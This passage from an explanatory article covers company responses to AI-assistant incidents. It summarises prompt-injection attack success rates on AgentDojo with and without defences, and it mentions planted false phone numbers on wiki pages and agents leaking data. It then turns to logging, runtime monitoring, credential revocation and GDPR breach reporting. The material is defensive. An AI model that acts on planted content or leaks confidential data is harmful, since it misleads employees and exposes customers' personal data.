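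With GPT-4o mini, an old and weak model, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 31.48 per cent of the time against an undefended agent and 0.64 per cent of the time against a defended one. The share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 70.1 to 60.8 per cent. In another test, the rate of leaks between agents and in final answers fell from 93.95 to 3.23 per cent.

The summaries still reveal whatever the company chooses to put in them, and the design depends on nobody having compromised the gateway or the sending program. Ma and Schmid also acknowledge that a loose policy can approve the wrong recipient. If the policy allows invoices to go to any outside address, the system will send one to the fraudster. A policy that accepts only addresses from the supplier register would prevent this.

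### Tracing a disclosure

Some false outputs will get past all of these controls. Ordinary logs may show nothing unusual, so the company needs a way to trace an employee's action back to the AI answer that prompted it.

A useful log entry for an assistant contains the question, the documents retrieved and their versions, the model's version, the answer, and any tool request, with its destination and approval. Suppose a supplier reports that a fraudster has been posing as its accounts department. The company can search the log for the fraudster's phone number and find that nine employees received it, all from the same wiki page. It can then ask each of them whether they rang it. Without the log, the company would know only about the employee who complained.

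*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for web applications that use language models, which includes monitoring them while they run. It would be worth raising an immediate alert when an agent contacts a new server or reads 300 records for one invoice query. Early detection reduces the total released because a planted number keeps deceiving people until somebody removes it. Meta took 44 days to discover that its support tool was sending reset links to strangers.

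Detailed logs contain the same confidential data as the conversations they record, and Ma and Schmid list logs among the places from which an agent can leak data. A company should restrict who can read them and delete them after a set period. Logs also omit telephone calls, questions that employees ask on their own phones, and anything that an outside supplier of the assistant doesn't record.

### Revoking secrets and removing the source

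If the clerk entered a password on a false site, the company should change it at once, end every open session and cancel any access keys that the account could read. It should also look for a recovery address or passkey that an intruder added, because either could let the intruder back in after the password changes. If a machine has a remote-control program on it, the company should take it off the network and use another machine to change passwords and cancel credentials. Investigators may want to copy the affected machine's contents first, but that shouldn't delay cancelling the credentials.

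Revocation works for secrets that the company can replace. The company can issue a new access key in minutes and a new bank account number with some trouble, but it can't take back a customer's address or medical details once a stranger has learned them. For such data, controls that prevent disclosure matter much more than controls that respond to it.

The false output may still reach the next employee who asks the same question. The company should first stop its own assistant from retrieving the planted page and block the false number or address in answers. It can then report the page to its host and the answer engine's operator. Copies may survive in other people's work. Netcraft found at least five developers who had copied the fake Solana service's code into their own public projects. If the error is in the model itself, the company may have to rely on the block until a corrected model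 is available. The company can check whether the fix has worked by asking the original question repeatedly, in several wordings.

### The duty to notify

Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation responsible for personal data to report a breach to its supervisory authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. A report made after 72 hours must give reasons for the delay. The organisation doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

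The regulation's definition of a breach includes unauthorised disclosure, whether accidental or unlawful. If the clerk reads a customer's details to a fraudster, that can be a reportable breach even though nobody hacked anything and every system worked normally. A limited company's account number is not usually personal data, but the name and direct line of its accounts manager are.

The reporting deadline runs from when the organisation becomes aware of the breach. If the clerk made the call on Friday and the company established on Monday at 10 a.m. that the man was an impostor, it would have until Thursday at 10 a.m. to report. The report must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the measures taken, with the approximate numbers of people and records affected where possible. The company can supply details in stages, which helps if it is still searching the logs for other employees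 who rang the number.

If a supplier runs the assistant and processes personal data on the company's behalf, the supplier must tell the company about a breach without undue delay. Article 34 requires the company to inform the people affected when the risk to them is high, with some exceptions. The company must record every breach, even one it doesn't have to report. Other laws and contracts may set different deadlines, so the company needs to know before an incident which authorities, customers and suppliers it must tell.
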